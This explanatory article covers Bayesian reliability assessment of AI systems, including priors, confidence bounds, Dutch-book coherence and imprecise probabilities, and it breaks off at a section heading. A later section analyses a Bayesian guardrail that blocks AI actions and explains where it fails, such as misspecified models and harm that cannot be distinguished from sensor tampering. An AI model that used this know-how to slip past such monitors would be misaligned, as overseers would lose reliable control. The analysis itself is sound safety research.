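# Bayesian probability in the reliability assessment of AI systems: conditions for valid application

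## What a Bayesian reliability estimate says and what it assumes

Bayesian reliability assessment is a statistical method for judging how often a system will fail in use. An assessor starts with a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, tests the system, updates the distribution with the results, and reports the probability that the system fails rarely enough for its purpose. Safety engineers have applied the method to systems such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, and researchers now apply it to self-driving cars and large language models.

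In a simple example, a company wants a language model to answer its customers' billing questions. Before launch, an assessor runs 2,994 test conversations, and the assistant completes all of them without a failure. With one common choice of starting distribution, the assessor can then be 95% confident that the assistant fails in at most 1 conversation in 1,000. The same calculation gives only about a 75% chance that the next 1,000 conversations will all go well. Both figures are correct, but they are probabilities of different things, and both depend on what the assessor assumed.

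### Failure and the conditions of use

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) defines a failure as an occasion when the system does not provide the required service under the specified conditions. So nobody can count failures until someone has written down what the service is. In Zhao's example, which is also a billing assistant, serious failures might include materially wrong guidance, disclosure of private account details, or a false report that a dispute is settled. An awkward phrase would not count.

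The assessor must also define what counts as one task and how to decide whether it failed. Here, a task is a whole conversation, which ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, is handed over to staff, or gives up. Engineers call the procedure for deciding whether a task failed the oracle. For reactor software, a written specification can provide the answer. For a chatbot, the oracle is often a panel of people who disagree or a second language model with its own biases, and any failure it misses is recorded as a success.

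The quantity under assessment is the failure probability: the unknown chance that the system fails on one randomly chosen task in real use. A random choice needs a distribution to choose from. That distribution is the operational profile, which gives the probability of each input that the system meets in real use. If P(x) is the probability of input x, and F(x) is the chance that the system fails on it, then the failure probability p is the sum over all inputs:

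p = Σ P(x) · F(x)

Half of that formula describes the users, so two customers of the same software can face different failure probabilities. Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. Someone who drew nine tasks in ten from the easier set and the rest from the other would see it fail about 13% of the time, or about 41% if the proportions were reversed.

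Counting bugs cannot replace this weighting. In a study of nine large IBM software products that Zhao describes, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

### How reliability differs from benchmark accuracy and safety

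Most published figures about language models are benchmark accuracies, meaning the share of right answers on a fixed set of questions. Benchmark accuracy differs from reliability, whose standard definition is the ability to perform as required, without failing, over a stated time and under stated conditions. This definition appears in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the AI guidance from NIST, the US standards institute. A later NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is closer to reliability, but questions similar to a benchmark's may not resemble those customers ask.

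Models with nearly perfect accuracy can also differ in ways that users would notice. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school mathematics problems. Models that all exceeded 99.9% accuracy differed in failure rate by a factor of up to 2.4. The failures were also clustered. For one model on one problem, about 82% of them came from variants containing the fraction 2/7, so a user whose exercises often included that fraction would see a much higher failure rate than the average.

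Some researchers use "reliability" more broadly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) scored 15 models on whether they behave the same way from run to run, keep working when prompts are reworded or tools fail, and signal when they are likely to be wrong. The researchers found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in these scores. This supports distinguishing reliability from accuracy, but the scores are not failure probabilities, so they don't show how often an agent will fail in use.

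Safety differs from reliability in that it concerns only harmful failures. As Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues point out in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), a system that fails often can be safe if its failures are harmless, while a system that rarely fails can be unsafe if one of its failures is catastrophic. The same statistics apply to safety if the assessor counts only the harmful failures, but identifying those failures requires a separate hazard analysis.

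### From clean tests to a posterior

Before looking at results, the assessor states a prior, a probability distribution that expresses their beliefs about p. The billing example uses a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes this as a common approach in safety applications. The uniform prior looks cautious because it puts the average failure probability at one half and gives only a 0.1% chance that p is 1 in 1,000 or less.

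The likelihood is the probability of the observed test results for each possible value of p. If every conversation has the same failure probability and none affects another, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. For 2,994 conversations, that chance is about 74% if p is 1 in 10,000, 5% if p is 1 in 1,000, and less than one in a trillion if p is 1 in 100. The clean record therefore almost rules out a failure probability of 1 in 100, but it does little to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from lower values.

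Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the posterior, the distribution of p in the light of the tests. Because the uniform prior is flat, the posterior here is just the likelihood rescaled, with density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. The area under that curve from 0 to a bound b is the posterior confidence in b:

P(p ≤ b, given n clean tests) = 1 − (1 − b)^(n+1)

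With b at 1 in 1,000 and n at 2,994, this comes to 95%. The tests have raised the assessor's confidence in the bound from 0.1% to 95%, so the range from 0 to 1 in 1,000 is now a 95% credible interval, meaning that it contains p with 95% posterior probability. Looser bounds need far fewer tests. In Zhao's illustration, the company would accept a serious-failure probability below 2.5%, and the formula gives 95% confidence in that after only 118 conversations without a serious failure.

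If k of the n tests fail, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. Its curve covers the range from 0 to 1 and tends to narrow as tests accumulate. Statisticians call this setup the Beta-binomial model. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) builds on Beta posteriors for the failure probabilities of language-model agents, with a set of priors instead of a single one.

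Evaluators of language models more often report the observed success rate with an error bar from the central limit theorem, a result about averages of large samples. When a model passes every test, that error bar has zero width, even though the true success rate is still uncertain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained it only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the Beta model performed well, and so did an older classical formula, the Wilson interval. The main simulation drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Beta model used as its prior, so the result shows how well the model works when its prior is right.

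### Why the next thousand tasks are less certain

The manager of the billing service may care less about p than about what will happen next month. If the assessor knew p, the chance of m successes in a row would be (1 − p)^m. Since p is uncertain, the assessor averages that chance over the posterior, and the average has a simple form:

P(next m tasks all succeed, given n clean tests) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

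For the next 1,000 conversations this is 2,995/3,995, or about 75%.

So there is a one in four chance of at least one failure in 1,000 conversations, despite the 95% confidence. The 95% is the probability that p is within the bound, and an assistant that meets the bound can still fail. If p is exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure in that many conversations is 63%; if p is half that, the chance is still 39%. Most of the risk comes from values of p inside the bound, which contribute about 21 of the 25 percentage points, while values beyond it contribute fewer than 4.

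Littlewood and Wright (1997) drew the same contrast in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. Their example was a reactor protection system with a target of 1 failure in 1,000 demands. A demand is an occasion when the reactor needs shutting down. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without failure give 99% confidence that the system meets the target, but leave an 18% chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000. Littlewood and Wright preferred to state the requirement as a prediction. They argued that people tend to treat 99% confidence in a bound as near-certainty that the system is as good as the bound, and that the bound alone gives no idea how bad the system might be if it falls in the remaining 1%.

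The prediction is much harder to satisfy. To reach a 95% chance that the next 1,000 billing conversations all succeed, the assessor would need 18,999 clean tests, more than six times as many as for the bound. A failure during testing also adds more tests under the prediction. In the reactor case, a single failure raises the total number of demands needed from 4,602 to 6,635 if the requirement is the 99% bound, and to 9,681 if it is the matching prediction for 1,000 demands. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also favour the prediction for language models, because standards define software reliability as the probability of failure-free operation over a stated period, whereas earlier statistical work on evaluations estimated only the failure probability.

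### Two meanings of confidence

The classical approach treats p as a fixed unknown number and gives it no probability distribution. In this approach, "95% confidence" means that a system with a failure probability worse than b would pass a test this long at most 5% of the time. For a bound of 1 in 1,000, this requires 2,995 clean conversations, one more than the Bayesian calculation. Littlewood and Wright proved that with a uniform prior the two requirements always differ by exactly one test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) nonetheless describes the two notions of confidence as having "radically different meanings".

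If 100 rival assistants each fail slightly more often than once in 1,000 conversations, an assessor who tests each on 2,995 conversations should expect about five to pass. The classical statement still holds, because bad systems pass only 5% of the time, but every assistant that passed is bad. How many of the passing systems are good depends on how many good ones were tested, and a prior can include that information while the classical calculation cannot. A uniform prior would also mislead here, because it does not describe this batch, but an assessor who knew something about the batch could replace it.

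In Littlewood and Wright's view, the classical method also has no proper counterpart to the 75% figure. The usual workaround is to treat the observed failure rate as the true one, which predicts no future failures if none have been observed.

### What the example takes for granted

In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) write that an assessor has to supply beliefs about the failure probability and a statistical model of how failures occur before testing begins. They stress that any such model is a postulate, and that nobody can be certain it is true of the system.

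The reactor case was a favourable one for such postulates. The parties agreed that a simulator could produce demands typical of real operation, and that they could tell whether the system had handled each one correctly. Demands on a real reactor also come far apart, so one is unlikely to influence the next. A billing assistant starts with fewer of these advantages, and its 95% and 75% are only as good as the following conditions:

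- The assessor's beliefs are coherent, that is, consistent with one another, so that no set of bets at the assessor's odds guarantees a loss.
- The assessor can justify the prior, because when the tests show no failures a different prior can lead to a very different posterior.
- The failure model fits, which here means that the conversations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.): each has the same failure probability, and no conversation affects another.
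- The tests represent real use, which requires what Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, call statistical testing (a random process produces test cases with the probabilities of actual use), along with an accurate oracle and the same version of the assistant in testing and in service.
- Any other evidence that enters the estimate, such as a design review or a filter that catches bad answers, combines with the test results by a sound rule that neither counts the same information twice nor assumes independence without grounds.
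- Someone checks the analysis, by trying other plausible assumptions and by comparing its predictions with what the assistant goes on to do.

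## What coherence requires of an assessor's beliefs

The assessor of the billing assistant reported only two probabilities. Most safety assessments contain many more, some for single claims about the system and some for combinations of claims. Coherence requires that these probabilities jointly obey the rules of probability. The best-known argument for coherence concerns betting. The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched it in 1926, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti arrived at it independently in work leading up to *La prévision* (1937).

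### A sure loss on three claims

Suppose the assessor considers two claims about the assistant's first year in service. Claim A is that it will never disclose a customer's private details, and claim B is that it will never falsely report a dispute as settled. The assessor gives each claim a probability of 0.9 and "A and B" a probability of 0.7.

In this argument, these probabilities serve as prices. Someone whose probability for A is 0.9 regards 90 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise, and will buy or sell at that price. An opponent can sell the assessor one ticket on A and one on B, and buy one on "A and B" from the assessor. The assessor pays $1.80 and receives 70 cents, a net cost of $1.10.

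| Outcome | Assessor collects on A and B | Assessor pays out on "A and B" | Result after the $1.10 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims true | $2 | $1 | −$0.10 |
| Exactly one true | $1 | $0 | −$0.10 |
| Neither true | $0 | $0 | −$1.10 |

The assessor loses money however the assistant behaves. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The cause of the loss is that the three numbers conflict. If each claim has only a 0.1 chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed 0.2, so "A and B" needs a probability of at least 0.8. It also cannot exceed 0.9, because "A and B" cannot be more probable than A alone. The general rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out, is:

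max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The Dutch book theorem extends this to all the rules of probability. As Hájek explains in *Dutch Book Arguments*, an opponent can construct a Dutch book against anyone whose prices include negative probabilities, assign a certainty less than 1, or fail to add up across mutually exclusive claims. The argument also needs the converse, that nobody can construct a Dutch book against prices that obey the rules, because otherwise obeying them might offer no protection. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman separately proved the converse in 1955.

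### Updating by conditioning

The three bets all take place at one time, so they don't settle how the assessor's probabilities should change when test results arrive. The Bayesian rule is conditioning. On learning evidence E, the assessor's new probability for a claim X should equal the old probability of X given E:

P(X | E) = P(X and E) / P(E)

Bayes' theorem is a way of calculating the conditional probability of X given E. De Finetti also gave this probability a betting interpretation, as the fair price of a bet on X that the seller refunds if E does not happen.

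The philosopher David Lewis devised a Dutch book against people who plan to update in any other way. Let X be the claim that the billing assistant meets its reliability target, and E the event that a planned test campaign ends without a failure. The assessor's probability for E is 0.5 and for "X and E" is 0.4, so the probability of X given E is 0.8. But the assessor is suspicious of clean records and plans to move only to 0.6 after seeing one. An opponent who knows this can offer three bets:

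- Before the tests, the assessor pays 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if X is true, with a refund if the campaign is not clean.
- The assessor also pays 10 cents for a ticket that pays 20 cents if the campaign is clean.
- If the campaign is clean, the opponent buys back the ticket on X for 60 cents, which the assessor now considers fair.

After a clean campaign, the assessor has lost 20 cents on the first ticket and made 10 cents on the second. After any other campaign, the assessor gets a refund on the first ticket and loses 10 cents on the second. The net loss is 10 cents either way. If the assessor planned to move to 0.9 instead, the opponent would take the other side of the two bets on X and sell the assessor, for 5 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if the campaign is clean. The assessor would then lose 5 cents either way. Only a plan to move to 0.8 protects the assessor from a certain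 loss of this kind.

The diachronic Dutch book argument, as stated in *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), concludes that an agent ought to plan to update by conditioning. *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* (Gallow, 2019) stresses that this conclusion also depends on what evidence could arrive. Lewis's version of the argument assumes that the assessor can list the possible findings in advance, that exactly one of them will occur, and that the assessor will then be certain of it. Testing does not always meet these assumptions, because a tester may discover a kind of failure that nobody had thought to list, and conditioning has no way to handle such a discovery.

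Uncertain evidence is easier to handle. Suppose the people grading the conversations can make mistakes, so the assessor ends up only 90% sure that the campaign was really clean. A rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey averages the conditional probabilities, weighting each by the assessor's new probability for its condition. If the probability of X is 0.8 given a clean campaign and 0.2 otherwise, the new probability of X is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74.

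### Objections to betting arguments

Betting prices are an imperfect guide to belief. Hájek gives the example of someone who accepts a gamble at poor odds because they need $1 for the bus home. A person may also hate gambling, or know that nobody will settle the bet. An assessor with incoherent beliefs can refuse to bet, and may never meet an opponent who wants to exploit them.

Another objection is to the argument's assumption that bets which are each fair on their own are also fair together. This assumption, called the package principle, can fail when one bet affects the value of another. For example, two prizes that are each too small to buy a bus ticket, but together cover the fare, may be worth little separately but a lot together.

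The philosopher David Christensen raised a different problem. If some authority tortured everyone whose beliefs broke the rules of probability, people would have a practical reason to follow the rules, but that would not show that their beliefs were faulty. The threat of losing money also seems to give people a practical reason to follow the rules without showing that anything is wrong with beliefs that break them.

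The usual reply goes back to Ramsey, although he mentioned the betting loss only in passing, and scholars still dispute what he meant to show by it (*Dutch Book Arguments*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On this reading, the loss is only a sign that the assessor values the same thing in two ways. In the example, buying tickets on A and B and selling one on "A and B" gives the same payoffs as a single ticket on "A or B". The assessor has therefore paid $1.10 for a ticket that can never pay more than $1. Christensen's version of the reply, in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, concerns which prices a person's beliefs justify as fair, whether or not the person ever bets. Critics answer that both versions still rely on the package principle.

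Another argument for coherence relies on accuracy instead of bets. It treats a probability as an estimate of the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, and measures how far off the estimate is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, James Joyce showed that for any incoherent set of probabilities, there is another set that is closer to the truth whatever the truth turns out to be. With squared error as the measure, the assessor's 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 are slightly less accurate in every case than 0.865, 0.865 and 0.73. If both claims are true, the total error falls from 0.110 to 0.109, and if both are false it falls from 2.11 to 2.03. This argument has its own premise, that squared error or something like it is the right way to measure inaccuracy.

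None of these objections justifies a safety report that gives two claims a probability of 0.9 each and gives 0.7 to both being true. One reader could infer from the 0.7 that there is a 30% chance of at least one claim being false, while another could infer from the two 0.9s that the chance is at most 20%.

### When tests share one unknown failure probability

The calculations for the billing assistant assumed that every conversation has the same unknown failure probability p. De Finetti found the idea of an unknown probability puzzling, because he held that probabilities are degrees of belief, and it is hard to see how a person's own degree of belief could be unknown to them. He solved this by starting from a judgement about the test results themselves.

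Results are exchangeable for an assessor if the probability of any sequence depends only on how many failures it contains, and not on where they come. With one failure in three tests, for example, the assessor considers it equally likely that the first, second or third test is the one that fails. De Finetti's representation theorem applies if the assessor would make this judgement however long the testing went on. It states that there is then exactly one distribution F over values of p such that, for every sequence of n tests with k failures:

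P(sequence) = ∫ p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) dF(p)

This is the i.i.d. model with F as the prior. An assessor who judges the results exchangeable therefore reasons as if each test failed independently with the same unknown probability p. The theorem also gives p a meaning that de Finetti could accept, namely the share of tests that would fail in the long run.

Exchangeable results are dependent for an assessor who does not know p. Under the uniform prior, the first conversation has a 1/2 chance of success, and the second has a 2/3 chance if the first succeeds. The results are independent only for an assessor who already knows p and so cannot learn anything about it from testing.

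The requirement that testing could go on indefinitely also matters. Suppose a benchmark has two questions, and the assessor knows that the assistant fails exactly one of them but not which. "Fail, pass" and "pass, fail" are equally likely, so the results are exchangeable. But no value of p, or mixture of values, gives zero probability to both "pass, pass" and "fail, fail". The same problem arises whenever testers draw questions from a fixed pool without replacement, though it becomes negligible when the sample is a small part of the pool.

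Whether exchangeability is a reasonable judgement depends on what the assessor knows. If the company changes the model after the 1,500th conversation, a failure after the change is different evidence about the version now in use than a failure before it. If failures tend to come in runs, four results that alternate between success and failure are less likely than four with the two failures side by side. In both cases the order of the results is relevant evidence, which the i.i.d. model discards.

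### What coherence leaves open

Two assessors can satisfy every requirement so far and still disagree widely. For example, one starts from the uniform prior, while the other assigns 99% probability to a failure probability of 1 in 500 and 1% to a failure probability of 1 in 2,000. Both observe 2,994 conversations without a failure. The first is now 95% confident that the assistant fails at most once in 1,000 conversations, but the second is only 48% confident. Both are coherent, so neither is open to a Dutch book. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians add further requirements, such as spreading probability evenly unless there is a reason not to.

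Assigning a probability of zero is more dangerous, because conditioning can never raise it. Suppose an assessor is certain from the start that p, the probability that the assistant fails a conversation, is at most 1 in 1,000. If the assistant then fails 50 of 1,000 test conversations, the assessor remains certain of the bound, and the posterior concentrates just below the highest value of p that the prior allows.

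One remedy is to reserve a probability of 1 for claims that the evidence logically guarantees, a condition called strict coherence. In 1955 Abner Shimony defended it with a variant of the Dutch book argument, showing that anyone who breaks the condition will accept bets that might lose and can never win. But as Hájek points out, strict coherence conflicts with conditioning, which makes the assessor certain of evidence that is not a logical truth. A milder version avoids this conflict and is enough for most purposes. Under it, the prior should not rule out any failure probability that the assessor couldn't rule out on other grounds.

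Coherent probabilities can also be badly calibrated, which means they don't match how often things happen. An assessor might be 90% confident that each of 100 systems is reliable when only 60 are. If the assessor paid 90 cents per system for a ticket that returns $1 if the system is reliable, the tickets would cost $90 and return $60. The $30 loss isn't a Dutch book, because the assessor's probabilities didn't guarantee it. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, separates the internal side of rationality, which is self-consistency, from the external side, which is agreement with the evidence. Coherence covers only the internal side, so assessors need separate tests of calibration.

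### Where the posterior goes as data accumulate

Free choice among priors is often defended on the grounds that enough data will eventually bring everyone to the truth, which is correct under certain conditions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) restates the classic result, which Joseph Doob proved in 1949. It applies to a finite or countable list of hypotheses that all make different predictions. If one of them is true and has a prior probability above zero, and the data are i.i.d., its posterior probability approaches 1 as data accumulate. When p can take any value in a continuous range, each single value has probability zero, so the prior must instead give positive probability to every interval around the true value.

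The speed of convergence depends on how differently the hypotheses predict. On average, each test raises the logarithm of the odds for the true hypothesis over a rival by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the rival predicts the data. If the true failure probability is 1 in 100 and the rival is 1 in 10, about 65 tests shift the odds by a factor of 100. If the truth is 1 in 10,000 and the rival is 1 in 1,000, the same shift takes about 6,900 tests. When failures are rare, beliefs may converge too slowly to settle a dispute about priors.

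Some philosophers also distrust what these theorems require of a believer. According to the summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology*, Gordon Belot complains that they require a kind of arrogance, because Bayesians must be fully confident of succeeding at things they are typically not good at.

When the model is misspecified, so that none of the hypotheses is true, the posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give an example with coin tosses that also applies to security testing. Suppose an attack on a chatbot succeeds exactly half the time, but the assessor considers only success rates of 40% and 60%, and thinks them equally likely. Each success shifts the odds toward 60% and each failure shifts them equally far toward 40%, so the odds wander at random. After 100 attempts there is about a 37% chance that the assessor is at least 98% sure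 of one of the two wrong answers. If the attempts continue forever, the assessor will swing between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other infinitely often.

More commonly, one wrong hypothesis predicts the data better than the others, and the posterior concentrates on it, because the odds between two wrong hypotheses shift towards the one with the smaller divergence from the truth. But the hypothesis that predicts best overall can predict poorly in the cases that matter most for safety. Suppose 99% of an assistant's tasks are routine and 1% are unusual, and that it fails on 1% of the routine tasks and 50% of the unusual ones. One hypothesis puts the failure rate at 1% for both kinds of task. The other puts it at 5% for routine tasks and 50% for unusual ones. After 10,000 tests, the posterior will almost always overwhelmingly favour the first hypothesis, because its failure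 rate for routine tasks is correct and those tasks make up most of the data, even though it understates the failure rate on unusual tasks by a factor of 50.

### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues wanted to use Bayesian inference as a guardrail that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the probability of harm is too high. They compare the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. Averaging the members' estimates could give the correct member too little weight. Acting on the most pessimistic estimate is safe, but it lets members with implausible theories veto actions. Their compromise is to use the most pessimistic estimate from members whose theories are still plausible given the data.

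To decide which theories are plausible, the method ranks them by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The bound is then:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the largest P(harm | τ) among the theories τ that the method keeps

This holds with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time step and for every proposed action, provided that α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. The data need not be i.i.d. The proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never drops below δ times its prior, so the method always keeps the true theory.

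The bound depends heavily on α. For example, three theories might have posterior probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the probability of harm from some action might be 0.1% under the first, 1% under the second and 40% under the third. If α is 0.04, the method keeps all three theories and the bound is 40%. If α is 0.1, it drops the third and the bound falls to 1%. The average weighted by posterior probability is about 2.3%.

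Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a reward is too large. The agent had to work out which of 1,024 possible reward rules was in force, starting with equal probability on each. With a very small α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, it blocked almost nothing and the agent often died early. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging over the posterior. A 95% guarantee would require an α below about 1 in 20,000, which is small enough to make the guardrail overcautious.

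In the simulation, the true rule was always among the 1,024 candidates, but outside a simulation nobody can check this. The proof requires the list to include the true theory, and the user must also know roughly how much prior probability that theory has to choose α. Bengio and colleagues state the first condition, and their own coin example shows that convergence can fail without it. The condition is slightly stronger than necessary, since another theory would suffice if it predicted the observations exactly as the true theory does and gave harm at least as high a probability. But someone would still have to show that the list contains such a theory, and for an AI system acting in the open world, that is close to showing that the model already covers every important hazard.

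Even if the true theory is on the list, the data may not identify it. A theory that harm occurs and a theory that the sensors record harm make identical predictions until someone tampers with the sensors, so no amount of data collected before then can distinguish them.

In a later paper on a related design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the limit explicit by defining safety relative to the Bayesian posterior, not to the truth. They accept that the posterior can be wrong because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior, and they leave open whether it accounts for the relevant hazards. The mathematics in both papers is sound, but in practice a guardrail of this kind would protect much better against known hazards of uncertain probability than against hazards that nobody had put into the model.

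### Sets of priors

The betting arguments assumed that the assessor will buy or sell each ticket at a single price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* recounts that the statistician Cedric Smith questioned this assumption in 1961 and that Peter Walley later built a full theory without it. An assessor might pay up to 90 cents for a ticket on claim A but refuse to sell one for less than 97 cents. Between those prices, the assessor declines to bet, which is reasonable when there is little evidence.

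Walley's minimum requirement is avoiding sure loss, which means that no combination of bets the assessor accepts is certain to lose money. Suppose the assessor will pay at most 90 cents for A, 90 cents for B and 70 cents for "A and B", but has not committed to selling at those prices. The original Dutch book no longer works, because it required the assessor to sell the "A and B" ticket for 70 cents. Buying all three tickets costs $2.50 and returns $3 if both claims are true, so a loss is not certain.

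The price of 70 cents for "A and B" is still too low. A ticket on "A and B" plus $1 in cash is always worth at least as much as a ticket on A and a ticket on B together, so someone who would pay $1.80 for that pair should pay at least 80 cents for "A and B". Walley's stronger condition, which he also calls coherence, requires the assessor to raise the price to at least 80 cents. An assessor who meets only the weaker condition has merely overlooked a consequence of their own prices, which can be calculated.

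These prices correspond to a set of probability distributions, called a set of priors or a credal set. The set contains every distribution that agrees with the few beliefs an assessor can justify. The prices avoid sure loss if at least one distribution satisfies them all. They are coherent in Walley's sense if each buying price equals the ticket's lowest expected value across the set.

The assessor updates every prior in the set by conditioning on the data and reports the resulting range. If the set contains just the priors of the two assessors who disagreed, the posterior confidence after the 2,994 clean conversations ranges from 48% to 95%. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor reports the least favourable value in such a range.

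New evidence can widen the range of probabilities. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, considers two tosses of a coin that is equally likely to land heads or tails each time, when nobody knows whether the first result influences the second. The probability of two heads can then be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. Learning that at least one toss was heads widens the range to between 0 and 1, because what this information implies depends on how the tosses are linked.

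A set of priors can also be too large for the assessor to learn from. A set of every possible prior includes one that assigns probability 1 to p being 1 in 100 and another that assigns probability 1 to p being 1 in 10,000. Tests without failures change neither prior, so the posterior confidence that p is at most 1 in 1,000 still ranges from 0% to 100% however long the testing continues. To learn from the tests, the assessor must exclude some priors and justify doing so.

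## Where priors come from and when they mislead

An assessor with no evidence beyond the tests usually picks a prior by convention. Otherwise, the prior can draw on the record of similar systems, verification work such as proofs about the code, expert judgement, or an AI model's predictions. The choice of prior matters most when the tests produce no failures.

### Default priors

The main alternative to the uniform prior is the Jeffreys prior, which Harold Jeffreys devised because a flat distribution expresses different beliefs depending on the scale used. A prior that is uniform over the failure probability p puts 90% of its weight on values above 1 in 10. A prior that is uniform over the order of magnitude of p gives the range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 the same weight as the range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. An assessor who claims ignorance about p could choose either, though they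 express very different beliefs. Jeffreys's rule leads to the same beliefs whichever scale an assessor applies it to. For a failure probability, it gives a density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is highest at the two ends of the range. The prior probability that p is at most 1 in 1,000 is then about 2%, compared with 0.1% under the uniform prior.

After 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability p is about 0.99% under the uniform prior and 0.64% under the Jeffreys prior. The Jeffreys prior gives the 0.99% bound after only about 193 tests without a failure, so switching from one conventional prior to the other reduces the number of tests needed by more than 100. If 30 of the 300 tests had failed, the bound would be about 13% under either prior.

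A prior that is flat over orders of magnitude has a worse problem, because it works well enough once tests have produced some failures but is unusable when they have produced none. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered it as a way of letting the data "speak for themselves". Its density has an infinite area near zero, and tests without failures cannot rule out values near zero, so the result cannot be rescaled into a probability distribution. Littlewood and Strigini instead used a flat prior over the failure rate, which they admitted was "rather unrealistic".

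An assessor can defend a default prior by trying several and showing that they all give nearly the same answer. This defence often fails when no failures have been observed, because the answers then differ from prior to prior.

### Ranking models with a uniform prior

A uniform prior need not change how language models rank against each other. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) proposed replacing two common scores with Bayesian estimates. These scores are average accuracy over repeated attempts at each question and Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. With a uniform prior, a model that answers a question correctly c times in N attempts gets an estimate of (c + 1)/(N + 2) for that question. Because the same formula applies to every model, the model with the higher average accuracy always has the higher Bayesian estimate.

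This holds as long as every model makes the same number of attempts. A model that is right on its only attempt has an average of 100% and an estimate of 67%, while one that is right on nine of ten attempts has an average of 90% and an estimate of 83%.

Hariri and colleagues also ranked 11 models on four sets of competition mathematics problems. On one set, the Bayesian ranking settled after an average of 27 attempts per question, compared with about 48 for the best version of Pass@k. Plain averaging gives the same ranking as the Bayesian method, so it would have done equally well.

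The Bayesian version adds a measure of uncertainty. In a simulation with 30 questions, two models had true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1%. With 80 attempts at each question, the ranking was correct only 84% of the time, and reaching 95% took about 199 attempts. Hariri and colleagues therefore advise against declaring a winner when credible intervals overlap. They also simulated informative priors based on results from an older version of each model. These priors improved the ranking when there were few new attempts, but including too many old results made it worse once there were more new attempts.

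### When test results correct a wrong prior

Suppose an assessor considers only two failure probabilities for the billing assistant, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, and gives the lower one a prior probability of 0.9. The chance of 1,000 conversations without a failure is 99.0% if the lower value is true and 90.5% if the higher one is. Observing such a record multiplies the odds on the lower value by only 1.09, which raises that value's probability from 0.9 to about 0.91.

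Now suppose the assessor is overconfident, and only 60% of the assistants they would rate this highly have the better failure probability. Of 100 such assistants, about 59 of the 60 better ones and 36 of the 40 worse ones will get through 1,000 conversations without a failure, so about 62% of those that pass are better. A prior of 0.6 would have given this answer. The assessor reports 91%, so the tests have barely reduced the original error.

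Raising a prior of 0.6 to 0.9 would take about 19,900 conversations without a failure. A single failure is much stronger evidence, because it is ten times as likely under the worse failure probability as under the better one. One failure in the 1,000 conversations would lower the assessor's 0.9 to about 0.50. But an assistant with the worse failure probability has less than a 10% chance of failing even once in 1,000 conversations, so the test usually won't correct a prior that is too high.

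The same number of tests is enough to correct the prior when the failure probabilities are higher. If the two candidates were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, then 1,000 clean conversations would raise priors of both 0.9 and 0.6 to posteriors above 99.99%. As a rough guide, a clean record can correct a prior when the number of tests is several times larger than one divided by the worse failure probability. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, this takes tens of thousands of tests.

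### The limit on demonstrating ultra-high reliability

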